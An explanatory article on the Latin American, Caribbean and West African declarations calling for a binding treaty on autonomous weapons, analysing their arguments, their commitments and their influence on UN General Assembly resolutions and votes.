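# The Belén, CARICOM and Freetown declarations for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

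## The three regional conferences and the stalled talks behind them

The Belén Communiqué, the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Freetown Communiqué are regional statements in which governments from Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa called for a binding treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Delegates adopted the first in Costa Rica on 24 February 2023, the second in Trinidad and Tobago on 6 September 2023 and the third in Sierra Leone on 18 April 2024. Some accounts wrongly group all three as "2023 declarations". The statements are political commitments and are not legally binding. The governments wanted a *legally binding instrument*, the diplomatic term for a treaty or a protocol to an existing treaty, which years of talks in Geneva had failed to produce. States in Geneva agreed in 2023 to work out elements of an instrument,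 and in November 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself, but they have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

### What such a treaty would cover

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapons system. Many use a version of the one proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. It describes a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention after someone activates it. The ICRC explained how such weapons work in its contribution to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the United Nations Secretary-General's report on the views of governments and others. The weapon holds a "target profile", a generalised description of what it may strike, and sensor readings that fit the profile trigger the attack.

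Suppose a soldier launches a small explosive aircraft over a stretch of road, and it is programmed to attack anything that matches the heat and shape of a tank. Half an hour later its sensors register a match and it dives. The soldier chose the area and the type of target, but not the specific vehicle or the moment of attack, and may never learn whether it was a tank or a tractor. A remotely piloted drone could be physically identical, but its pilot watches a screen and decides to fire at a particular target. Orr (2023), the ICRC's director for the Americas, warned in the speech *Regulating autonomous weapons* that a software update or a change in military doctrine could turn many of today's remote-controlled weapons into autonomous ones. Press coverage often blurs the distinction. The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023) simply gave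 "drones" as an example of autonomous weapons.

States disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Several governments told the United Nations that a weapon should still count if human input makes no real difference to the choice of target. Several wanted to exclude certain automatic missile defences, which armed forces have used for decades. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to be autonomous, since, as Singapore pointed out, ordinary rule-based programming can be enough. States also disagree about the word "lethal", which the Geneva talks use. Costa Rica drops it because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon, while China insists on it.

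The three regional groups want to preserve what they call *meaningful human control*. Roughly, this means that a person must understand the weapon and the situation well enough to judge an attack, and must still be able to intervene. The phrase has no agreed legal definition. The governments that wrote to the Secretary-General suggested elements of one, such as adequate information about the system and its surroundings, limits on where and for how long it operates, and a way to switch it off. There was also an objection that focusing on meaningful human control was not useful. The ICRC's reading is less demanding than the phrase sounds, because it holds that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon at every stage.

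All three conferences backed a treaty model called *prohibitions and regulations*, or the "two-tier approach", which would ban some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the rest. The ICRC's version would ban weapons whose effects a user cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people. The tank-hunting aircraft above might stay legal if its users kept it away from civilians, limited the number of its strikes and could, as far as feasible, call it off. Many other governments also support two tiers, but some would ban only weapons that cannot comply with existing humanitarian law. Using such weapons is already unlawful, so agreement on two tiers is little guide to how much a treaty would forbid.

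### How one state can stop the Geneva talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which states add separate protocols on particular weapons. The ICRC (2026) cites Protocol IV as the precedent because it banned blinding laser weapons before they were widely used. CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts, made up of diplomats and legal, military and technical specialists, now does the detailed work. The group can draft and recommend, but the convention's members set its mandate and must decide whether to negotiate a protocol.

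The convention's parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes only if no party objects. If one delegation refuses a text, the chair can weaken it until the objection is withdrawn or abandon it. The convention had 128 parties by September 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025), so one party can block a proposal that the other 127 support.

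By early 2023 supporters of a treaty had made many proposals but could not get them adopted. A group of 13 states, including Costa Rica, Argentina, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, had proposed a draft sixth protocol to the CCW in July 2022, and 70 states had joined a statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly that October. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, an article by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, dates the last substantive agreement in the CCW to 2019, when members adopted guiding principles. It names India, Russia and the United States as consistent opponents of a treaty, and says Russia had repeatedly blocked a move to negotiations since 2021. Docherty and Wareham campaign for a treaty, and they call the talks "deadlocked", which is a little too strong.

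The experts did agree on a report in May 2023, three months after the Belén conference, but reaching consensus weakened its content. The chair's draft required systems to be predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. Most delegations supported that requirement, but the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) recorded that it was dropped from the final version. The remaining prohibition was on using autonomous weapons that are incapable of being used lawfully, which in the ICRC's judgement added nothing to existing law.

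### La Ribera de Belén, 23–24 February 2023

Costa Rica responded by gathering its own region outside the CCW. Its government and the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a local non-governmental organisation, held a conference for Latin American and Caribbean states on the social and humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons. It was the first regional meeting of governments on the subject. The communiqué is named after La Ribera de Belén, in the province of Heredia, though many reports place the meeting in neighbouring San José. The conference took place close to the expert group's meetings in Geneva. The group's chair had held an online consultation on 20 February, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Work on autonomous weapon systems gets underway in 2023* (2023), and its formal session opened in early March.

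Thirteen countries from outside the region sent observers, including Russia and the United States, two of the treaty's main opponents. Just Security lists the others as Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria and the Philippines. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, both urged a binding treaty in speeches to the delegates. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for such a treaty, had a strong presence. Its members held an international meeting just before the conference, and Docherty gave the delegates a presentation on the harm autonomous weapons could do in war, policing and border control.

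Sources disagree on how many states adopted the communiqué. The usual figure is 33, given by the British campaign group Article 36 in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) and by the president of the ICRC in a speech, but the ICRC's May statement gives 32. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) and Human Rights Watch (2023) say "more than 30". *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (Scoop, 2023), a New Zealand campaign's press release, attributes the call to 33 states but lists only 29 from the region as participants.

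There seems to be no official list of the states that adopted the communiqué. The full text, which Costa Rica sent to the United Nations in 2024, refers only to "the delegates of the Latin American and Caribbean States" without naming the states. The New Zealand list has 29 countries and omits Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Including those four brings the total to 33, which is also the number of members that OPANAL's *Comunicado de los Estados Miembros* (2024) gives for the body overseeing the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone. The figure of 33 therefore most likely counts the whole region rather than the delegations present. But Wareham (2023), speaking at the CCW less than two weeks after the conference, credited the communiqué to "nearly every country" in the region, which is inconsistent with all 33 adopting it. "More than 30" is the safer figure for adopting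 states, while only 29 participants have been named.

The communiqué carries no signatures and has no procedure for ratification, although Amnesty described the event as a "signing". It gained political weight a month later. On 25 March 2023, the Ibero-American heads of state and government met in Santo Domingo and issued a special communiqué "echoing" the Belén text and repeating most of it. The Ibero-American summit brings together Spain, Portugal, Andorra and 19 Latin American states, including Nicaragua, but not the English-speaking Caribbean.

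### Port of Spain, 5–6 September 2023

Besides the veto, Caribbean states had a more basic problem with the Geneva talks, which was that most of them had no seat there. CaribMagPlus (2023) reported from a July 2023 workshop in Trinidad and Tobago that only four members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) were parties to the CCW. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Jones, who heads CARICOM's Implementation Agency for Crime and Security (IMPACS), complained at the workshop that hardly any Caribbean state had attended the talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. IMPACS ran the workshop with the UN's disarmament office and European Union funding to encourage more Caribbean states to join the convention. Two months later, IMPACS hosted a conference on autonomous weapons outside the convention.

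IMPACS organised *The Human Impacts of Autonomous Weapons* with the office of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, Stop Killer Robots and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that belongs to the campaign. Campaigners therefore had a larger formal role than in Costa Rica. A crime and security agency was also a fitting host because the region was particularly worried about weapons in the hands of gangs and traffickers. The attorney general, Reginald Armour, and the minister of national security, Fitzgerald Hinds, spoke at the opening, as did Maritza Chan Valverde, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, who had helped to present the Belén text in February. Orr, speaking for the ICRC, urged delegates to agree a strong declaration.

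CARICOM (2023) described the attendees only in general terms, as government representatives from its member states, officials from unnamed observer countries, and regional bodies such as the Caribbean Court of Justice and the Regional Security System, a defence arrangement among eastern Caribbean states. Grenada's ambassador to the UN was at the adoption, according to a photograph caption, and InDepthNews' *Caribbean moving against killer robots* (2023) mentions Barbados and Belize. As with Belén, there is no public list of the governments that agreed to the text. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) reports that the agreement followed a series of consultations.

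The CARICOM declaration was issued by the representatives at one conference, and CARICOM's press office presented it as a step in "advancing CARICOM's position". The community's heads of government, its highest authority, do not appear to have endorsed it since. In that respect, it has less standing than its title suggests, and less than the Belén declaration has in Latin America, where presidents and prime ministers took up the wording within weeks.

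### Freetown, 17–18 April 2024

Sierra Leone offered to host a West African conference after the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons on 22 December 2023. The Calabash Newspaper's *Freetown to Host Inaugural ECOWAS Summit on Autonomous Weapons Security* (2024) reports that Sierra Leone's mission in Geneva briefed the ambassadors of the other members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) on 4 April 2024. Delegates met two weeks later at Freetown's Bintumani Conference Centre. In *Keynote Address*, Bio (2024) called the conference the first African regional gathering on the subject. Its communiqué refers to the General Assembly resolution and to the Belén and CARICOM texts.

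The presence of Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, gave Freetown a higher political profile than a meeting of officials would have had. Conteh (2024), in *ECOWAS Adopts Communiqué on Use of Autonomous Weapons in Sub-Region*, also reports speeches by the foreign ministers of Sierra Leone and The Gambia and by Abdel-Fatau Musah, the ECOWAS commissioner for political affairs, peace and security. Nakamitsu sent a video message. Sierra Leone's foreign ministry organised the event with the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law, a Sierra Leonean civil society group. Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, sat on an expert panel about how to combine prohibitions with regulations.

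It is again unclear which governments supported the communiqué, and this matters more here because Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all under military rule, had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS. They were still formally members in April. ECOWAS's *Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) speaks for "representatives of ECOWAS Member States" but does not list the states. Whether the three sent anyone is unclear, so this document alone is not enough to count every ECOWAS member as a supporter.

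In its submission to the United Nations a month later, Sierra Leone overstated the communiqué by calling it "the agreed position" of the ECOWAS states on the need for a treaty. The delegates had pledged support for urgent negotiations, but on regional policy they had endorsed only "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position". The Authority of Heads of State and Government, the body that could make the communiqué settled ECOWAS policy, does not appear to have adopted it.

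## What the declarations argue and what they commit states to

All three declarations argue that without meaningful human control over the use of force, armed forces will breach legal and ethical duties, and nobody will clearly answer for the results. They also argue that existing law does too little to secure that control, so states need a treaty. The regions' other concerns differ, and the CARICOM declaration goes furthest in describing what a treaty should ban.

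### From human control to a treaty

West African delegates stated the starting premise most directly in ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference* (2024), which calls meaningful human control "critical for upholding ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations". Legally, an attacker must tell civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. A sensor can match a shape to a target profile, but whether the harm is excessive depends on who is nearby and what the attacker hopes to gain. Several governments told the United Nations that machines cannot reproduce this judgement, but Russia said autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators. If the machines improve, the legal objection gets weaker.

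Costa Rica considers it unacceptable to delegate life-and-death decisions to a weapon because doing so reduces human beings to data points. This ethical objection would apply equally to a weapon that never hit the wrong person. The Caribbean and West African delegates called this concern "digital dehumanisation".

The next premise is that human control is needed to ensure what the Belén declaration calls "individual accountability and State responsibility", which are separate in law. Suppose a commander launches an autonomous weapon and its software mistakes farmers for fighters. To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor generally has to show that the person meant the harm or knowingly accepted the risk. That may be hard to show if the commander trusted the test results and the programmer had never heard of the farmers' village. Russia answers that responsibility lies with the official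 who assigns the weapon its task and orders its use. That identifies a person, but a court may hesitate to punish someone for an attack they could not foresee.

The worry about responsibility is weaker for states, because a government answers for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a machine made the mistake. Cuba told the United Nations that autonomy could make it "difficult or impossible" to attribute unlawful acts to a state or an individual, which seems overstated for states.

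The Belén and Freetown delegates both then argued that these dangers call for stronger law. If using an uncontrollable weapon is already illegal, it isn't obvious why states need another law against it, and neither group addressed this directly. A group of 16 states that includes Costa Rica and Sierra Leone came closer in 2024, when it wrote that current humanitarian law "does not hold all the answers". The best version of this argument is that existing law imposes duties on attackers without settling how much human control those duties require. Existing law also regulates the use of weapons much more than their manufacture or sale. Opponents of a treaty think the existing rules are sufficient.

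Even if states need clearer rules, those rules could be voluntary. On 16 February 2023, a week before the Belén conference, the United States proposed non-binding guidelines on military AI. The Netherlands issued a "call to action" the same day and later listed 57 countries that had endorsed it, according to Just Security. The Belén delegates asked for binding rules instead, but said little about why voluntary ones would not be enough. The Caribbean's own experience is mixed. Jamaica's ambassador, speaking at the UN for CARICOM's 14 member states, said that non-binding agreements had been "of tremendous assistance" against the illicit arms trade (Wallace, 2023, *First Committee General Debate*).

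All three groups also called the matter urgent. The ICRC gives the clearest explanation, which is that the risks to civilians will be much harder to contain once armed forces have widely deployed autonomous weapons.

### The Martens Clause

The Belén declaration calls for new rules "grounded in the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, which the declaration does not name. Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat, introduced the clause at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and states have repeated versions of it in later treaties, including the preamble to the CCW. Under the clause, civilians and combatants still have the protection of customary law, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience when no treaty covers a case. An army therefore cannot argue that a new weapon is lawful simply because no treaty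 mentions it.

Human Rights Watch (2025) argued in a statement for a UN meeting that the Martens Clause obliges states to take ethical concerns into account, and that autonomous weapons threaten both of its parts. The principles of humanity require humane treatment and respect for life and dignity. People treat each other humanely partly because they feel compassion, which machines do not feel. "Public conscience" is harder to assess because states have no agreed way of measuring it. The Belén communiqué lists many who had asked for a treaty, including three UN special rapporteurs, scientists and civil society. The list seems like evidence of public conscience, though the delegates did not present it that way.

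Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens clause. Some think a weapon can be unlawful simply because it offends humanity or public conscience, while others see the clause as a reminder that customary law still applies. Governments are also divided. Several told the United Nations that using autonomous weapons without human control would probably violate the clause, while several thought that applying humanitarian law properly was the most effective way to address ethical concerns.

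The Belén delegates did not have to settle this question because they cited humanity and public conscience as grounds for new rules, without claiming that the clause already bans these weapons. This use of the clause is more modest and easier to defend.

### What the Caribbean added

Caribbean governments already had long experience of gun crime when they took up the issue of autonomous weapons. Wallace told the UN that CARICOM's members do not make or export conventional weapons and are not large importers of them, yet must divert money from their development budgets to deal with illegal guns. Sir Ronald Sanders, a Caribbean diplomat, told the Port of Spain conference that autonomous weapons were "a clear and present danger" to the region and that governments should seriously consider banning them.

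The delegates wanted a treaty that would address "diversion", the movement of weapons from lawful owners into illegal hands through theft, corruption or resale. Sources differ slightly on whose hands they meant. The passage CARICOM quotes refers to "non-state armed groups and terrorist groups", while Stop Killer Robots has "criminals and terrorist groups". The difference matters because a street gang is not necessarily an armed group under the law of armed conflict. But CARICOM's press release mentions gangs in its own commentary, so they were clearly part of the concern.

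The Caribbean delegates' wording on domestic security is ambiguous. They referred to the challenges that autonomous weapons pose to "law enforcement and border security", which could mean police facing a gang's weapons or police using such weapons themselves. Human Rights Watch is worried about police use, and warns that an abusive government could use autonomous weapons to frighten people away from protests. Ordinary policing is governed by human rights law, which limits force more strictly than the law of armed conflict does, so a treaty confined to armed conflict would miss much of what the delegates raised.

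They also wanted states to address discrimination by race, ethnicity, nationality, class, religion, gender and age. If the data used to build a weapon's target profile associate a certain skin colour or style of dress with danger, the weapon will repeat that association each time it searches for a target. Fiji made a similar argument to the United Nations, citing algorithmic bias in civilian policing and criminal sentencing.

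The Caribbean delegates wanted two bans. One would cover "unpredictable or uncontrollable" weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, and the other would cover weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons". States would regulate other autonomous weapons. This is close to the ICRC's proposal. The bans also cover the same two kinds of weapon that Docherty (2023) singled out at the Belén conference, in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*. The delegates at Belén adopted neither ban.

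The second ban, on targeting people, is more demanding because it would apply even to a predictable weapon that its user could switch off. When Wallace presented the declaration to the UN a month later, he mentioned only the ban on unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons. He may just have been summarising, but the omission leaves some doubt about how firmly CARICOM's governments support the second ban.

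### What West Africa added

The Freetown delegates said that weak international regulation of the arms trade had worsened several armed conflicts in their region. They feared that autonomous weapons would become "increasingly easy to replicate" and that criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups would trade in them. Copying is a different problem from the diversion of weapons such as rifles, because anyone who obtains targeting software can install it on as many suitable drones as they can buy.

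The West African states at Freetown expected the spread of autonomous weapons to bring arms races and conflict escalation, and to undermine the region's efforts to build peace through economic and political integration. They did not explain how escalation would happen, but other governments told the United Nations that a state that risks fewer of its own soldiers may use force more readily, and that opposing machines may react to each other faster than their commanders can intervene.

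The delegates also wrote that AI could support economic growth if states developed and shared it equitably, but could otherwise deepen existing inequalities. According to InDepthNews, Caribbean delegates asked donors for money, technical help and training so that "technological disparities" would not leave their states more vulnerable. In *Strained missions*, a study of small states' diplomacy on autonomous weapons, Bhila (2024) argues that these states will probably suffer more than military powers because they lack systems to detect the weapons and defend against them.

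Sharing technology can conflict with controlling weapons, because software that recognises vehicles for a traffic authority can also be used in a weapon. The Freetown delegates wanted wider access to AI and tighter control of autonomous weapons, but did not say at what point a treaty should start restricting shared technology.

### How much the texts settle

| | Belén | CARICOM | Freetown |
|---|---|---|---|
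| Weapons to ban | Unspecified; the aim is to guarantee meaningful human control | Unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control; weapons designed or used against people | Unspecified "specific prohibitions" |
| Weapons to regulate | Unspecified | All other autonomous weapons | Unspecified |
| Non-state actors | No mention | Diversion to armed groups, terrorists and criminals | Trade with criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups |
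| Domestic use | No mention of policing; cites human rights law | Law enforcement and border security | No mention of policing; cites human rights law |
| Forum named | None for the negotiations; recommendations to the CCW and "other multilateral forums" | Encourages work in the UN General Assembly and other inclusive forums | None |
| Deadline | None; "urgent negotiation" | "Urgent pursuit" of a treaty | None; "urgent negotiation" |

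The Belén declaration does not define autonomous weapons. It refers mostly to "autonomy in weapons systems", which could cover a missile that steers itself to a target a person has chosen. Neither it nor the Freetown declaration defines meaningful human control, although both depend on the concept. The Freetown declaration notes the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty but omits the 2026 date attached to it. Sierra Leone restored the date when it submitted the text to the United Nations.

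The vagueness probably made agreement easier, because Cuba and Argentina can both support "prohibitions and regulations" if these are not specified. Cuba wants to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate "semi-autonomous" ones, which it says include drones. Argentina wants to balance defence needs with humanitarian protection, and considers the CCW the appropriate place for the talks.

The delegates promised mostly diplomacy. At Belén they acknowledged "the need for further actions", including promoting urgent negotiations, advancing common positions and working with civil society. The word "commit" appears only in that list, so on a strict reading they only acknowledged a need to commit themselves. Article 36 still considers the communiqué a commitment to a clear common goal, which is a fair political reading, but concedes that it sets no specific roadmap. The Freetown delegates did explicitly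 commit themselves, but to much the same activities.

The Caribbean delegates promised somewhat more. They agreed to keep a unified position in all relevant forums and expected national legislation to follow a treaty. Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general said he would recommend that the cabinet start work on a law.

Neither the Belén nor the Freetown declaration commits states to stop developing or buying autonomous weapons, even temporarily. In its submission to the United Nations, Sierra Leone called for West African standards for the "procurement, transfer, and deployment" of such weapons, which suggests that it had not ruled out owning them.

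### A drone that leaks to a gang

Suppose an army buys a thousand cheap drones that recognise people carrying rifles and dive at them. A corrupt officer sells thirty to a drug gang, and the gang releases them near a police station.

The CARICOM proposal would make this drone illegal from the start, because its makers designed it to attack people. If the treaty also banned possession, and the army's government had joined and complied, the army would have had none for the officer to sell. If the drone instead recognised only armoured vehicles, the army could keep it, subject to regulation, and the officer could still sell it. It is unclear whether the gang would be using it "against persons" if they then sent it against a police vehicle with officers inside. The Belén and Freetown texts do not make clear whether either version should be legal.

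Regulation could make the anti-vehicle drone less useful to a thief. Governments have suggested to the United Nations that states should register and track autonomous weapons, prevent unauthorised access and build in self-deactivation. A gang could do less with a drone that needs an access code and works only in a fixed area, at least until someone removed the restrictions. The Freetown declaration describes the danger of trafficking but proposes no such safeguard, and the Belén declaration does not mention non-state actors. When Ibero-American leaders repeated the Belén text a month later, they added a reference to the responsibility of "non-State armed groups", but that would help little against a gang operating outside any armed conflict.

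Costa Rica told the United Nations in 2024 that criminal groups could use autonomous weapons to protect drug shipments, control territory and attack the police, and that hackers could change a weapon's targets.

The use of autonomous weapons by gangs and other armed groups is still mostly a forecast. Bhila notes that the first recorded use of an autonomous weapon is believed to have been in Libya in 2020. By 2025, Mexican cartels and jihadist groups in the Sahel were attacking with small armed drones, but as far as is publicly known, a person piloted nearly all of them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover piloted drones. A drone that finds its own target would give a gang an advantage because it does not need a skilled pilot or a radio link that the police could jam.

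### Criminals and treaties

Supporters argue that an arms treaty restricts a gang's suppliers, even though a gang that ignores the law against murder will not obey the treaty itself. The treaty binds governments, which control armies, license manufacturers and approve exports. For example, the cluster munitions treaty bans all use, production, transfer and stockpiling, according to *The St. George's Commitment on Universalization and Implementation* (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2020). The draft protocol that Costa Rica, Sierra Leone and others proposed in the CCW would similarly ban the development, production, possession and transfer of autonomous weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control.

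CARICOM has long made the same case about guns. Wallace told the UN that a strong and universal Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, could eliminate diversion. In 2025 CARICOM again called the treaty a key instrument against diversion. But it had been open for signature for ten years when Wallace spoke, and in the same speech he described crime in the region as "unprecedented". Six weeks later Caribbean states still deplored the diversion and trafficking of firearms, in a joint statement published by the UN's regional disarmament centre, UNLIREC (2023). This suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons would reduce diversion rather than end it. It doesn't show that the Arms Trade Treaty failed, since trafficking might have been worse without it and not every exporter has joined.

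The reply is weakest for the weapons the Freetown delegates feared, which are easy to copy, and strongest for those that only a well-equipped manufacturer can produce. If a gang can combine a commercial drone with freely available recognition software, it doesn't need a corrupt officer, and controls on military stocks won't stop it. States would then have to control civilian components, and some governments have already told the United Nations that they oppose undue restrictions on transfers of the technology.

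A treaty would also do little about exports from countries that stay outside it. Just Security lists China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States among the countries investing heavily in autonomous weapons. Even Russia has recommended precautions to the United Nations that include keeping such weapons away from non-state actors. Governments that reject a ban could therefore support export controls and secure storage out of concern about gangs and terrorists.

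## How far the declarations shaped the General Assembly's resolutions

The UN General Assembly suited the three regional groups better than the Geneva talks did. All 193 UN members belong to it, including the Caribbean states outside the CCW, and a majority is enough to pass a resolution, so Russia alone cannot block one. But the Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are only recommendations. It can request a report, call a meeting or urge governments to negotiate, but it cannot oblige them to.

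The Assembly adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons between 2023 and 2025, and its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed another in October 2026. The regional declarations probably helped put the subject on the Assembly's agenda and keep it there. But none of the three resolutions started the treaty negotiations that the declarations called for.

### What the Assembly decided

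Members vote twice on each text. The First Committee, on which every member sits, votes in October or November, and the full Assembly, known as the plenary, usually follows in December. The totals can differ simply because some delegations miss one of the votes.

| Resolution | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Plenary (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
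| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

The plenary figures come from United Nations voting records. The 2023 committee figure comes from a UN press release reprinted in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The other two committee figures come from campaigners, Human Rights Watch (2024) and Stop Killer Robots, in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

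In the first resolution, 78/241, the Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise, but its request was modest. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, regional organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry, and to report back. The United States voted in favour despite opposing a binding treaty, so a yes vote did not imply support for one.

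UN officials wrote to governments on 1 February 2024, and the Secretary-General's report, A/79/88, reproduced the replies that arrived by 25 May. Costa Rica sent in the Belén declaration and Sierra Leone the Freetown one, so two of the regional declarations became part of the Assembly's documents. The 19 Latin American members of the Ibero-American summit also joined Spain, Portugal and Andorra in a collective reply.

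The United Nations report lists no reply from CARICOM or any of its 14 UN member states, although the Assembly had specifically invited regional organisations to contribute. The report therefore lacks the unified position that delegates had promised in Port of Spain. ECOWAS did not reply either.

In the second resolution, 79/62, the Assembly decided to hold two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, preferably after a meeting of the expert group in Geneva. The consultations were open to all states, regional organisations and civil society. Participants were to discuss the Secretary-General's report in a way that supported the expert group, but had no mandate to negotiate. The Assembly also urged the group to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025", a year earlier than its mandate required.

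Governments held the consultations in May 2025. States outside the CCW could take part on equal terms, whereas in Geneva they could attend only as observers. The Assembly did not schedule another round, but in its third resolution, 80/57, it noted the consultations "with appreciation" and encouraged "further exchanges".

That resolution called on the CCW's members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots regretted that the resolution did not launch negotiations itself, but it still went further than the previous one, which had mentioned negotiations only when describing the Secretary-General's appeals. However, an "instrument" need not be binding, and the Assembly was asking the CCW to do work that a single state there can block.

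In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour when the First Committee voted again, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support in the committee has therefore hardly changed since 2023. The conference in Geneva the next month left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

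### Which text came first

The Belén conference took place eight months before the First Committee's first vote, and the Port of Spain conference eight weeks before. Both were early enough to influence resolution 78/241. Jamaica's ambassador presented the CARICOM declaration to the committee in October 2023, while members were considering the draft.

Latin American governments had also repeated their call elsewhere by then. After the Ibero-American leaders took up the Belén text in March 2023, the Organization of American States and Central American regional bodies issued their own. This gave diplomats several agreed statements to cite in New York. But many of the same governments belong to all these bodies, so the later texts show persistence more than new support.

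The Assembly adopted its first resolution four months before the Freetown conference, so the conference could not have influenced it. The resolution did influence the conference, whose West African delegates cited it in their communiqué. Seven months later, the Assembly cited the conference.

The timing shows only that influence was possible, because supporters of a treaty were active in several places during 2023 and a resolution in November would have followed all of that activity.

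### The wording

The Assembly acknowledged the regional conferences but not the demands made there. The first resolution mentioned the meetings in Costa Rica and Trinidad and Tobago. The second referred to "the latest regional conferences", hosted by the Philippines in December 2023 and Sierra Leone in April 2024. It listed them alongside an international conference in Vienna and a summit in South Korea on the responsible military use of AI. Diplomats often thank the hosts of meetings in this way, which does not mean they endorse what the delegates agreed there.

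The 2025 resolution, 80/57, no longer mentions any regional conference, although it still thanks regional organisations in general terms.

The declarations' most distinctive phrases are also missing from the 2024 and 2025 resolutions. Instead of "meaningful human control", both refer to "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", which a government could accept without agreeing that a human must control each attack. Neither resolution mentions the dictates of public conscience, digital dehumanisation or a ban on weapons that target people.

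Both resolutions mention the treaty only as something the Secretary-General has called for, and the second uses weaker wording. In 2024 the Assembly noted his repeated calls "to urgently conclude negotiations" on a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. A year later it noted his calls "to commence negotiations", along with his remark that the work in the CCW was moving in the right direction. The wording may have changed partly because negotiations had not begun, which made concluding them urgently unrealistic.

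Two passages in the resolutions resemble the regional texts. Both resolutions warn that autonomous weapons may spread to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", which is close to the Caribbean concern about diversion and the West African concern about trafficking. Both also call for help to close "digital divides" and for developing countries to have a proper say. Neither passage is good evidence of borrowing, because many governments share these concerns and UN documents often use similar language.

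### Diplomats and sponsors

The roles of Costa Rica and Sierra Leone are stronger evidence of influence than the wording of the resolutions. Maritza Chan Valverde, the Costa Rican ambassador who had helped to present the Belén text, chaired the First Committee in the autumn of 2024, when it approved the second resolution. As chair she did not decide what the resolution contained, but her election meant that one of the treaty's most active supporters was managing the committee's business.

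Costa Rica and Sierra Leone were among the 21 states that submitted the 2025 draft resolution. The United Nations document also lists Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela, so six of the 21 were Latin American and one was West African. No CARICOM state was on the list, although other governments added their names later.

Sponsoring a resolution takes more commitment than voting for it, because sponsors usually help to negotiate the text and persuade others to support it. By this measure, the Latin American call had several active backers in New York, the West African one depended heavily on Sierra Leone, and the Caribbean states mostly voted without sponsoring.

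Costa Rica and Sierra Leone already supported a treaty before they hosted the conferences. Both had proposed a draft protocol in Geneva in July 2022. They hosted the conferences because they wanted a treaty, and they backed the resolutions for the same reason.

### How the regions voted

There is no official list of the governments that adopted each declaration, so the tally below counts whole regions. It covers the two plenary votes for which the United Nations' published voting records give each country's position.

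| Region | December 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean (33 states) | 27 for, 6 not voting | 30 for, 1 abstaining, 2 not voting |
| CARICOM's UN members (14 of those 33) | 9 for, 5 not voting | 13 for, 1 not voting |
| ECOWAS (15 states) | 8 for, 1 against, 1 abstaining, 5 not voting | 14 for, 1 not voting |

Better attendance accounts for most of the rise in support, which was especially large in West Africa. Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, and Saint Kitts and Nevis did not vote in 2023 and voted in favour in 2024. So did Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Sierra Leone itself. Twenty-six countries missed the first plenary vote, held three days before Christmas, compared with nine a year later.

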